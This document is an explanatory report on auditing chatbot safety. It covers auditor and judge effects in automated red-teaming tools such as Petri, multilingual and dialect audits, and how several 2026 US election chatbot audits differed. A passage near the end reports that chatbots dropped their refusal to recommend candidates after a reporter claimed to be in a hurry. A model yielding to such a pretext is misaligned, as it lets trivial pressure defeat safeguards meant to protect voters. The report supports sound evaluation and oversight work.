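Using the strongest available model as auditor can hide the differences between models. The copies without refusals already score close to the bottom of the scale, so when a stronger auditor finds more failures in the ordinary models, their scores move closer to those of the copies. With a 35-billion-parameter judge, moving from the 35- to the 122-billion-parameter auditor lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest target and from 0.995 to 0.905 for the middle one. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the ordinary models all scored within such a narrow band that the differences between them disappeared.

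An auditor that makes every target fail can't rank them, even if each failure it finds is real. Researchers who are looking for failures should use the strongest auditor they can get. Those who want to compare targets need an auditor that some targets withstand better than others, and they need to report which one they used, because a weak auditor can make a poor model look safe. The materials given to the auditor also matter, as Slater and colleagues found when they gave theirs a codebase.

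### Applying the checks to Petri

Gautam and colleagues ran the same checks on Petri 2.0, using the same scenarios and local models. Petri's score for generally concerning behaviour performed well, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every combination, and the target was again the largest factor.

Other scores failed. The score for bizarre behaviour depended mostly on the target, but it responded to the model's capability rather than to whether it refused harmful requests, and its AUROC for the three sizes of target was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54. The score for admirable behaviour depended on the judge at least as much as on the target. Of Petri's 38 scores, 13 never registered anything in these conversations, and only 14 changed clearly when the target's refusals or size changed.

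Researchers have to check each score they plan to report, rather than the tool as a whole, against a known difference in the behaviour that score measures. For example, Petri's score for encouraging a user's delusions barely changed when the target model no longer refused requests. The score may be insensitive, or refusals may have little to do with how a model handles delusions, and this comparison can't show which.

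### Borealis and Gemma 3 in Norwegian

To show how an agency might use the results, Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes. They ran each of 36 Norwegian scenarios on healthcare, language, public services and safety ten times, with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as both auditor and judge. The last three columns give Borealis's figure minus Gemma's in percentage points. A negative difference in the critical rate, the share of worst possible grades, means Borealis did better.

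| Size | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language only | Critical rate, language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 | 3.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 13.7 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12B | 42.3 | 35.3 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27B | 43.7 | 37.6 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis had the better overall score and fewer critical failures at every size, though at 1B the difference in scores was within the noise. On the language scenarios, which model was safer depended on the measure. At 27B, Borealis had the higher average but more critical failures. Gautam and colleagues conclude that an agency should look at categories and critical failures as well as the overall score.

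The advice is sound, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. The published percentages are consistent with eight language scenarios run ten times each, which would make the 3.8-point gap a difference of three conversations out of 80. The 30-point gap in critical failures on healthcare at the 4B size is far more convincing. An agency also shouldn't assume that a safer model is safe, since the 27B Borealis model, the best of the eight, failed critically in 15.3% of conversations and got the top grade in only 21.7%.

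NbAiLab made an early 4B version of its model by giving Gemma 3 4B further training, and warns in its description, *borealis-4b-instruct-preview*, that this version "has not been safety-aligned yet". If Gautam and colleagues tested this version, it scored 14 points higher than Gemma 3 4B without any safety training of its own. Perhaps the further training improved its Norwegian and the judge rewarded clearer answers. In that case the score partly measures command of Norwegian, which an agency may value but wouldn't count as safety.

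The three checks don't establish construct validity, which Gautam and colleagues leave to local experts. No person labelled the responses, and the local models in the validation all came from the Qwen family. The checks covered eight scenarios, whereas the case study used 36 scenarios and new targets. Under the researchers' rule, new scenarios make a new instrument, so the version that produced the Norwegian comparison hasn't passed the checks.

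### Changing the language

Gautam and colleagues also ran Qwen and Gemma models on separate sets of Norwegian and English scenarios. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen led Gemma by 62 points in English (84 against 22) but by only 16 in Norwegian (60 against 44). Every Qwen model did better in English than in Norwegian, and every Gemma model did worse. The English scenarios weren't translations of the Norwegian ones, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the change. The judge was a Qwen model, which may have added to Qwen's lead. Even so, anyone relying on the English result would have greatly overestimated Qwen's lead on the Norwegian scenarios.

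Translating one set of prompts avoids some of these problems. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes did this in ten languages. They tested two open models on privacy, crime, copyright and jailbreaks. A third model judged the responses, and people who knew each language checked its verdicts.

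The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement also exceeded 5% in Farsi, French and Korean, but not in English. The models' rates of acceptable responses in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of their English rates, so judging errors of this size could create or hide a difference between languages. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by using the human labels for their safety results, but most languages had few annotators and each result comes from one run.

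The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often because a response gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the model explained what the sample needed and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the annotator thought the response enabled the test.

Some prompts also stopped testing what they were meant to test. One concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was no longer a failure. The wording of refusals also varies by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid saying no directly, so a script that searches for a translation of "I can't" would miss many refusals.

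Model judges carry over to other languages better when the decision is simple. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a model judge and human annotators labelled responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi as safe or unsafe, with agreement (Cohen's kappa) between 0.81 and 0.84. *IndicSafe* (2026) had GPT-4o choose among four labels, including "refusal" and "ambiguous", and compared 3,000 of its verdicts with those of bilingual annotators. Kappa averaged 0.63 across languages. Other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

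*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges outside English or in several languages. In eight, the researchers didn't check the judge at all, and in some of the others they checked it only where checking was easiest. One team built a judge for five languages but compared its judgments with people's only in English.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether five judges, including GPT-4o, gave an item the same verdict in different languages. According to the review, agreement across 25 languages was low, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Newer judges may be more consistent across languages, but a good result in English is not evidence that they are.

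### Dialects and products without an API

Harvey and colleagues had to audit Amazon's Rufus by hand because it had no API. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported shoppers asking, and used a program based on linguists' records to rewrite them in five other varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean. They added versions without capitals or punctuation, and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts, which they typed into Amazon's app.

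One grammatical feature explained many of the wrong answers. African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be". When a question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly on 6% of prompts (6 of 108). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed on 69% (25 of 36) and searched for other products instead. The questions were otherwise identical, so the missing verb very probably caused the failures, and Amazon's engineers would know what to fix.

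The comparison between dialects is less certain. The program covers far more features of Appalachian English than of Chicano English, and it left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, so a small effect for Chicano English may be due more to the program than to the chatbot. Harvey and colleagues also limit their claim to text written in a dialect, because no speakers of these dialects wrote the prompts.

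They then tried building a copy, a shortcut for auditing products without an API. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt posted online as Rufus's and used a script to ask it the questions. The copy and the real product agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, for example by asking for clarification. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each did so in a random 5% of its answers, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance.

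The copy also had no product pages, so it couldn't reproduce the failure with the missing verb. Harvey and colleagues advise against relying on a copy when the underlying model or system prompt is unknown, as both were for Rufus. Even a good copy can't be used to test behaviour that depends on a part it lacks. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot uses a calculator, so auditors can't test its arithmetic on a copy without one.

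The audit's findings about Rufus may not describe today's product. Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" in May 2026. It now chooses among several models, including Claude Sonnet, and remembers a customer's earlier activity. Harvey and colleagues asked each question once because Rufus kept giving the same response. Anyone repeating the audit would have to check whether it still does.

Stanusch and colleagues measured how often chatbots replaced their answers to election questions with a fixed message saying that they couldn't discuss the topic, and found large differences between languages. Microsoft Copilot did this for 93% of English questions about the European election but only 23% of Greek ones. For the US election, the rate was 96% in English and 20% in German. An audit in English alone would have overestimated how often Copilot applied this safeguard in Greek and German.

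The fixed message is easy to recognise in any language, so this measure works well for comparing languages on Copilot. It works less well for comparing chatbots, because a developer can also train the model itself to answer cautiously, and the count leaves that caution out. Gemini blocked 98% of the questions and ChatGPT very few, but a low rate doesn't prove that a chatbot is less careful. Stanusch and colleagues did, however, find false answers from ChatGPT, such as the claim that no EU country makes voting compulsory.

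In a retest three months later, Copilot blocked only about 30% of the questions in each of four languages. The gap between languages had nearly closed because Copilot was blocking far fewer questions in English than before.

### A procedure for moving an audit

The Norwegian charity could adapt the consumer group's audit in five steps.

1. Run a pilot of about 30 questions and have Norwegian speakers with medical knowledge read every response. They should look for stock replies, answers in the wrong language, and questions that make no sense in Norway. Vij and colleagues gave unusable responses a label of their own, since gibberish is harmless but isn't a safe answer.
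2. Decide what counts as a good response for this product. Harvey and colleagues point out that withholding a direct answer is a failure in a shopping assistant but may be exactly what a tutor should do. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the charity has to decide whether sending people to a pharmacist is good service or a way of avoiding the question.
3. Test a known contrast in the behaviour itself. The charity can't alter the pharmacy's chatbot, but it can take another model through an API and tell one copy to agree with whatever the user believes. If the scores don't separate that copy from an ordinary one in Norwegian, the audit should stop there. Passing shows only that the instrument detects a blatant difference, so a milder instruction makes a better second test.
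4. Check the judge again on responses from the new product. In the tests by Gautam and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter judge dismissed 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated severe, while the larger local judges dismissed about 10%. The charity needs people's labels as well, because GPT-5 can be wrong too. It could also translate the judge's instructions and add a second judge, as the government institutes did in a later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).
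5. Look for a floor or a ceiling. The 1B versions of Borealis and Gemma 3 scored 4.6 and 3.8 out of 100, which left almost no room for one to do worse than the other. If every target in the pilot is that close to either end, the charity should change the scenarios or the auditor before the main audit and run all the targets again.

After these changes the charity has a new instrument, so it can't compare its percentages with the consumer group's. Gautam and colleagues list what a report on such an audit should disclose. With additions for an audit that has moved, the minimum is:

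- the scenarios or prompts and their version, who translated and checked them, and every change from the original audit;
- the exact target, auditor and judge, the dates, and whether the responses came from an API, a website or a copy;
- the rubric, turn limit, sampling settings and number of repeats;
- the results of the known contrast, and the judge's error rates for each target and language;
- the scores and differences with their intervals, the results by category, and the rate of the worst failures;
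- the claims that the results don't support, such as legal compliance or safety in general.

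## How several audits of chatbots on the 2026 US elections differed

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several groups asked much the same chatbots about voting and published failure rates from 0% to 48%. The rates were unlikely to match because each group used its own test, but readers can trace some of the differences to the researchers' choices by consulting the original reports.

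The earliest audit, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), put common voting questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results. In June, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. In October, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported the Washington Post's test of addresses across the country. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced interim results from the largest audit, which the firm Dewey Digital ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

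| | States United | de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | Schaul and Duncan (Washington Post) | Gardner (Innovating for the Public Good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Google AI Overview | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | Six, including ChatGPT, Claude, Alexa+, Google AI Mode and Perplexity | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Overviews and AI Mode |
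| Access route | Websites | API with web search; Meta's chatbot by hand | Not confirmed | API for part of the research |
| Prompts | Standard questions on registration, dates, polling places, postal voting and candidates | 15 voter questions and 5 loaded questions for each of ten states | A request for a full voter guide to one address | Google autocomplete searches about 63 close races |
| Languages | English | English and Spanish | English | English, with four questions also in Spanish |
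| Answers | 497, then 402 | 2,400 | More than 3,000 | 151,872 collected; error rate from an October sample |
| Scorer | Researchers | Analysts after a first pass by a model; a model for loaded questions | Not confirmed | Not stated in the announcement |
| Error | Any false claim that researchers could check | False, outdated or incomplete answer | No congressional district, or the wrong one | Answer wrong or outdated on a stated fact |
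| Dates | September–October 2025, January–February 2026 | June 2026 | Published October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Headline result | 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT), then 0% | 29% of English voter questions | 48% named no district; 22% of the rest were wrong | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics |

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME on 10 September, reported that a new study had found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. The study was almost certainly ISD's audit, not the one by States United. ISD's report came out that month, covered all three chatbots that Nix names (Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude) and gave a figure of 29%. States United didn't test Claude and found no factual errors in its latest round.

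### What counted as an error

Much of the gap between ISD's 29% and Gardner's 13.9% comes from what each audit counted. In the ISD audit, de la Fuente and colleagues graded 16% of the English answers to voter questions as incomplete, 6% as outdated and 6% as false, for a total of 29% after rounding. Gardner counted only answers that were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. By that definition, ISD's rate is about 12%, close to Gardner's. The match may be partly luck, because the two audits tested different products with different questions in different months.

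Both groups also estimated how many answers could harm a voter. Gardner estimates 5.9%, counting answers that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues estimate 12%, and describe the incomplete answers as merely lacking useful information. But their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. If the analysts followed those rules, all 29% could cause someone to lose their vote.

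States United counted incomplete answers separately from errors, which helps explain its 0% error rate. When researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. States United didn't count these omissions as errors because the candidates ChatGPT did name were real.

The 0% also includes answers that could hardly have been wrong, because they were lists of links and contained no claim about a deadline. Google began to replace its written summaries of election topics with these lists around 2 February, partway through the second round. All 79 answers from one of the three test conditions, a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic sites, had this format. The second round also used only about 30 different questions, many of them repeated. Even though none produced an error, the true share of such questions that do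 could be as high as about 9%.

In the Post's figures, 48 of every 100 voter guides named no congressional district, about 11 named the wrong one and about 41 named the right one. The error rate was 22% among guides that named a district and 11% among all guides. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but Schaul and Duncan explain that this was only because they usually didn't name a district. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presented the 48% as a rate of wrong information, which is more than four times the share of guides that named the wrong district.

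In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described another audit, in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

### Prompts and products

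The audits' tasks also varied widely in difficulty. States United asked for facts such as the date of the general election in Michigan, which is the same in every state. The Post's request required a chatbot to match a street address to a district and list every race on the ballot. ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being disputed in court, and it warns that its results don't estimate performance nationwide. One of its questions was whether Pennsylvania would tell voters about a mistake on a postal ballot. In at least one language, every model wrongly stated that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could invalidate the ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

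Small differences in what a question asks can matter as much. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the number and 4 explained the signature check. An audit that used only the direct question would have made the same models look much better informed.

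The models did better on ISD's loaded questions, which were about disputed claims such as voting by noncitizens. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers. The 29% figure doesn't include these answers. Most of the claims had already received a lot of press coverage, so the models may do worse on a new local rumour.

Gardner's prompts used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions. They therefore reflect what people search for, though people may write differently to a chatbot. The nonprofit also tested attack lines, but only ones against Democratic candidates.

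The choice of products can also affect an audit's average. In Gardner's audit, one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven products had equal weight in the 13.9% average, leaving out Claude and Copilot would lower it to about 8%. ISD didn't test Copilot, and States United didn't test either Claude or Copilot.

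The Post's ranking of chatbots needs similar care. The six chatbots produced 3,000-odd guides in total, an average of roughly one for each of the little over 3,100 counties in the United States. If each chatbot received different addresses, some may have had easier ones.

### Access route, date and language

ISD sent its questions to five models through OpenRouter. Scarso and colleagues found that models can score differently there than through the companies' own APIs. De la Fuente and colleagues turned web search on, but acknowledge that the API may lack election safeguards that voters get. They tested Muse Spark by hand on Meta's chatbot, and warn that its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Muse Spark had the lowest score, with 61% of English answers correct and complete, but the different procedure could explain some of the gap.

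The audits' dates matter when comparing their results because the chatbots kept changing. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan supplier of voting information, and ISD's June results may not fully reflect those partnerships. The Post still found significant errors in October. After its reporters contacted the companies, OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides, so a repeat of the test would have measured different behavior.

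States United's error rate fell between 2025 and 2026, but its audit also changed. The first round asked three questions in six states, and the second asked a wider range of questions in three states. Comparing only the questions and states that appear in both rounds would give a fairer estimate of how much the chatbots improved.

The source used to check chatbots' answers can change during an audit. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) describes a polling firm, Wedgewood Polls, that admitted on 20 October to fabricating its data. Chatbots' answers about 15 races had included its numbers. A researcher who checked those answers a week earlier could have found the same polls in The New York Times' polling data and marked the answers correct.

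Language is the only factor that ISD's design isolates well, because each model received the same questions in English and Spanish. In English, 71% of answers were correct and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish, mostly because Spanish answers left more out. Gardner also found that chatbots did worse in Spanish, but in a different way. They gave a refusal, an error message or nothing at all 32% of the time when asked voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

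None of the audits shows how much an answer depends on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project on that question, but the project's researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

In June, 64% of Claude's English answers in ISD's audit were correct and complete. In October, Gardner found Claude wrong or outdated on a third of voting questions. It isn't possible to tell from these figures whether Claude got better or worse, because the questions, states and definition of an error also changed, and perhaps the model too. Researchers could isolate the effect of the definition by scoring one audit's stored answers under another's rules, and ISD offers its full data to researchers who ask. To separate the effects of route and date, they would need to collect new answers by sending the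 same questions through both routes on the same days, then again later.

### Where people did the scoring

States United's audit was manual. Researchers put the questions to the chatbots and coded the answers against official state websites. ISD's was partly automated. Software collected the answers from five of the six models it tested. For voter questions, a language model then compared each answer with a prepared reference and listed possible mistakes and omissions, and seven analysts decided the grade. If the analysts saw that list first, it may have led them to grade more answers as incomplete. The analysts graded 300 answers a second time to check their consistency, but the report's description of its methods doesn't give the rate of agreement.

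ISD's set of loaded questions came closest to a fully automated audit. For five models, software sent the questions and a language model scored the answers. Analysts then checked 5% of the scores, about 30 answers, and put the scoring model's accuracy at 92% to 100%. Thirty answers are too few to measure that model's errors for each of six targets in two languages.

Dewey Digital built its own software for the largest audit, whose 151,872 answers would be hard to read by hand. Gardner and Chambers (2026), in *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*, say that people made extensive quality checks on the final collection of 312,734 answers. This doesn't establish whether a person or a model gave each answer its first score. A program could easily compute the Post's main measure by looking up the district for an address, but it isn't confirmed that the Post scored its guides this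 way.

### The developers' replies

Companies mostly responded to the audits by promising to investigate or describing their safeguards. Google, for example, told the Post that its systems check generated claims against trusted data. Amazon went further and paused Alexa's voter guides.

In a separate test by NPR, the US public broadcaster, five chatbots all declined at first to recommend candidates in New York races (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Most stopped refusing when the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative persona, though not to an independent one. OpenAI replied that the test was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to treating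 the result as a rate, but the test still showed that an excuse as ordinary as being in a hurry could get past the safeguard.

Anthropic said that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations in one week of September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information. Errors about deadlines could therefore affect far more people than lists of candidates to vote for.

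### The dispute over Claude's error rate

Anthropic also disputed Gardner's result for Claude. It told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the API. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers in a separate internal test and found them similar.

The objection is plausible because API and website scores often differ, but its strength depends on which safeguards were missing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two that apply on Claude.ai: a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality, and a banner that directs voters to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. Neither would correct a wrong registration deadline in the answer, though the banner could lead a voter to the right one.

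When web search was on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it for 95% of Anthropic's test questions about the midterms, but a test through the API may run without it. Anthropic had also recently announced that it would add official state voting information to Claude.ai conversations. A test without these features could have made Claude look more out of date than it was for the public.

The other audits don't settle whether Anthropic's explanation is right. ISD also reached Claude through an API, so the low score it gave Claude may have the same flaw. The Post found that Claude named the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. That would be evidence against Anthropic's explanation if the Post used Claude.ai, which isn't confirmed.

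Companies raised the same objection in 2024. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how reporters responded by asking the public versions of four chatbots six questions. Some answers were better than those from the API. For example, ChatGPT and Claude now correctly explained that Texas bans campaign clothing near polling places, but Claude also linked to a Nevada voting website that doesn't exist. The retest used questions that the models had already got wrong through the API, so some answers would probably have improved on a second try through the API too. The public ChatGPT also ran an older model than the one tested through the API.

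The best evidence on this dispute would be the nonprofit's comparison, if it published the questions, dates, model names, search settings and full answers, and explained what it meant by "comparable". People who didn't know whether an answer came from the API or Claude.ai could then score both sets under the same rules. If Claude.ai was also wrong about a third of the time, missing safeguards don't explain the result. If it was wrong about a tenth of the time, like ChatGPT, the published figure applies to the API and not to the product most voters used.

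With one answer per route, that comparison would need about 45 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from one in three to one in ten. It would need about 310 to detect a drop of ten percentage points. If the nonprofit compared only a few dozen answers, it could have missed a moderate difference and still honestly called the two routes comparable.

A new test would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic has since changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai. Anthropic could help by identifying which safeguards were missing from the API in October. If it can still run that month's version of Claude.ai, it could also test that version on the nonprofit's questions with each safeguard on and off.
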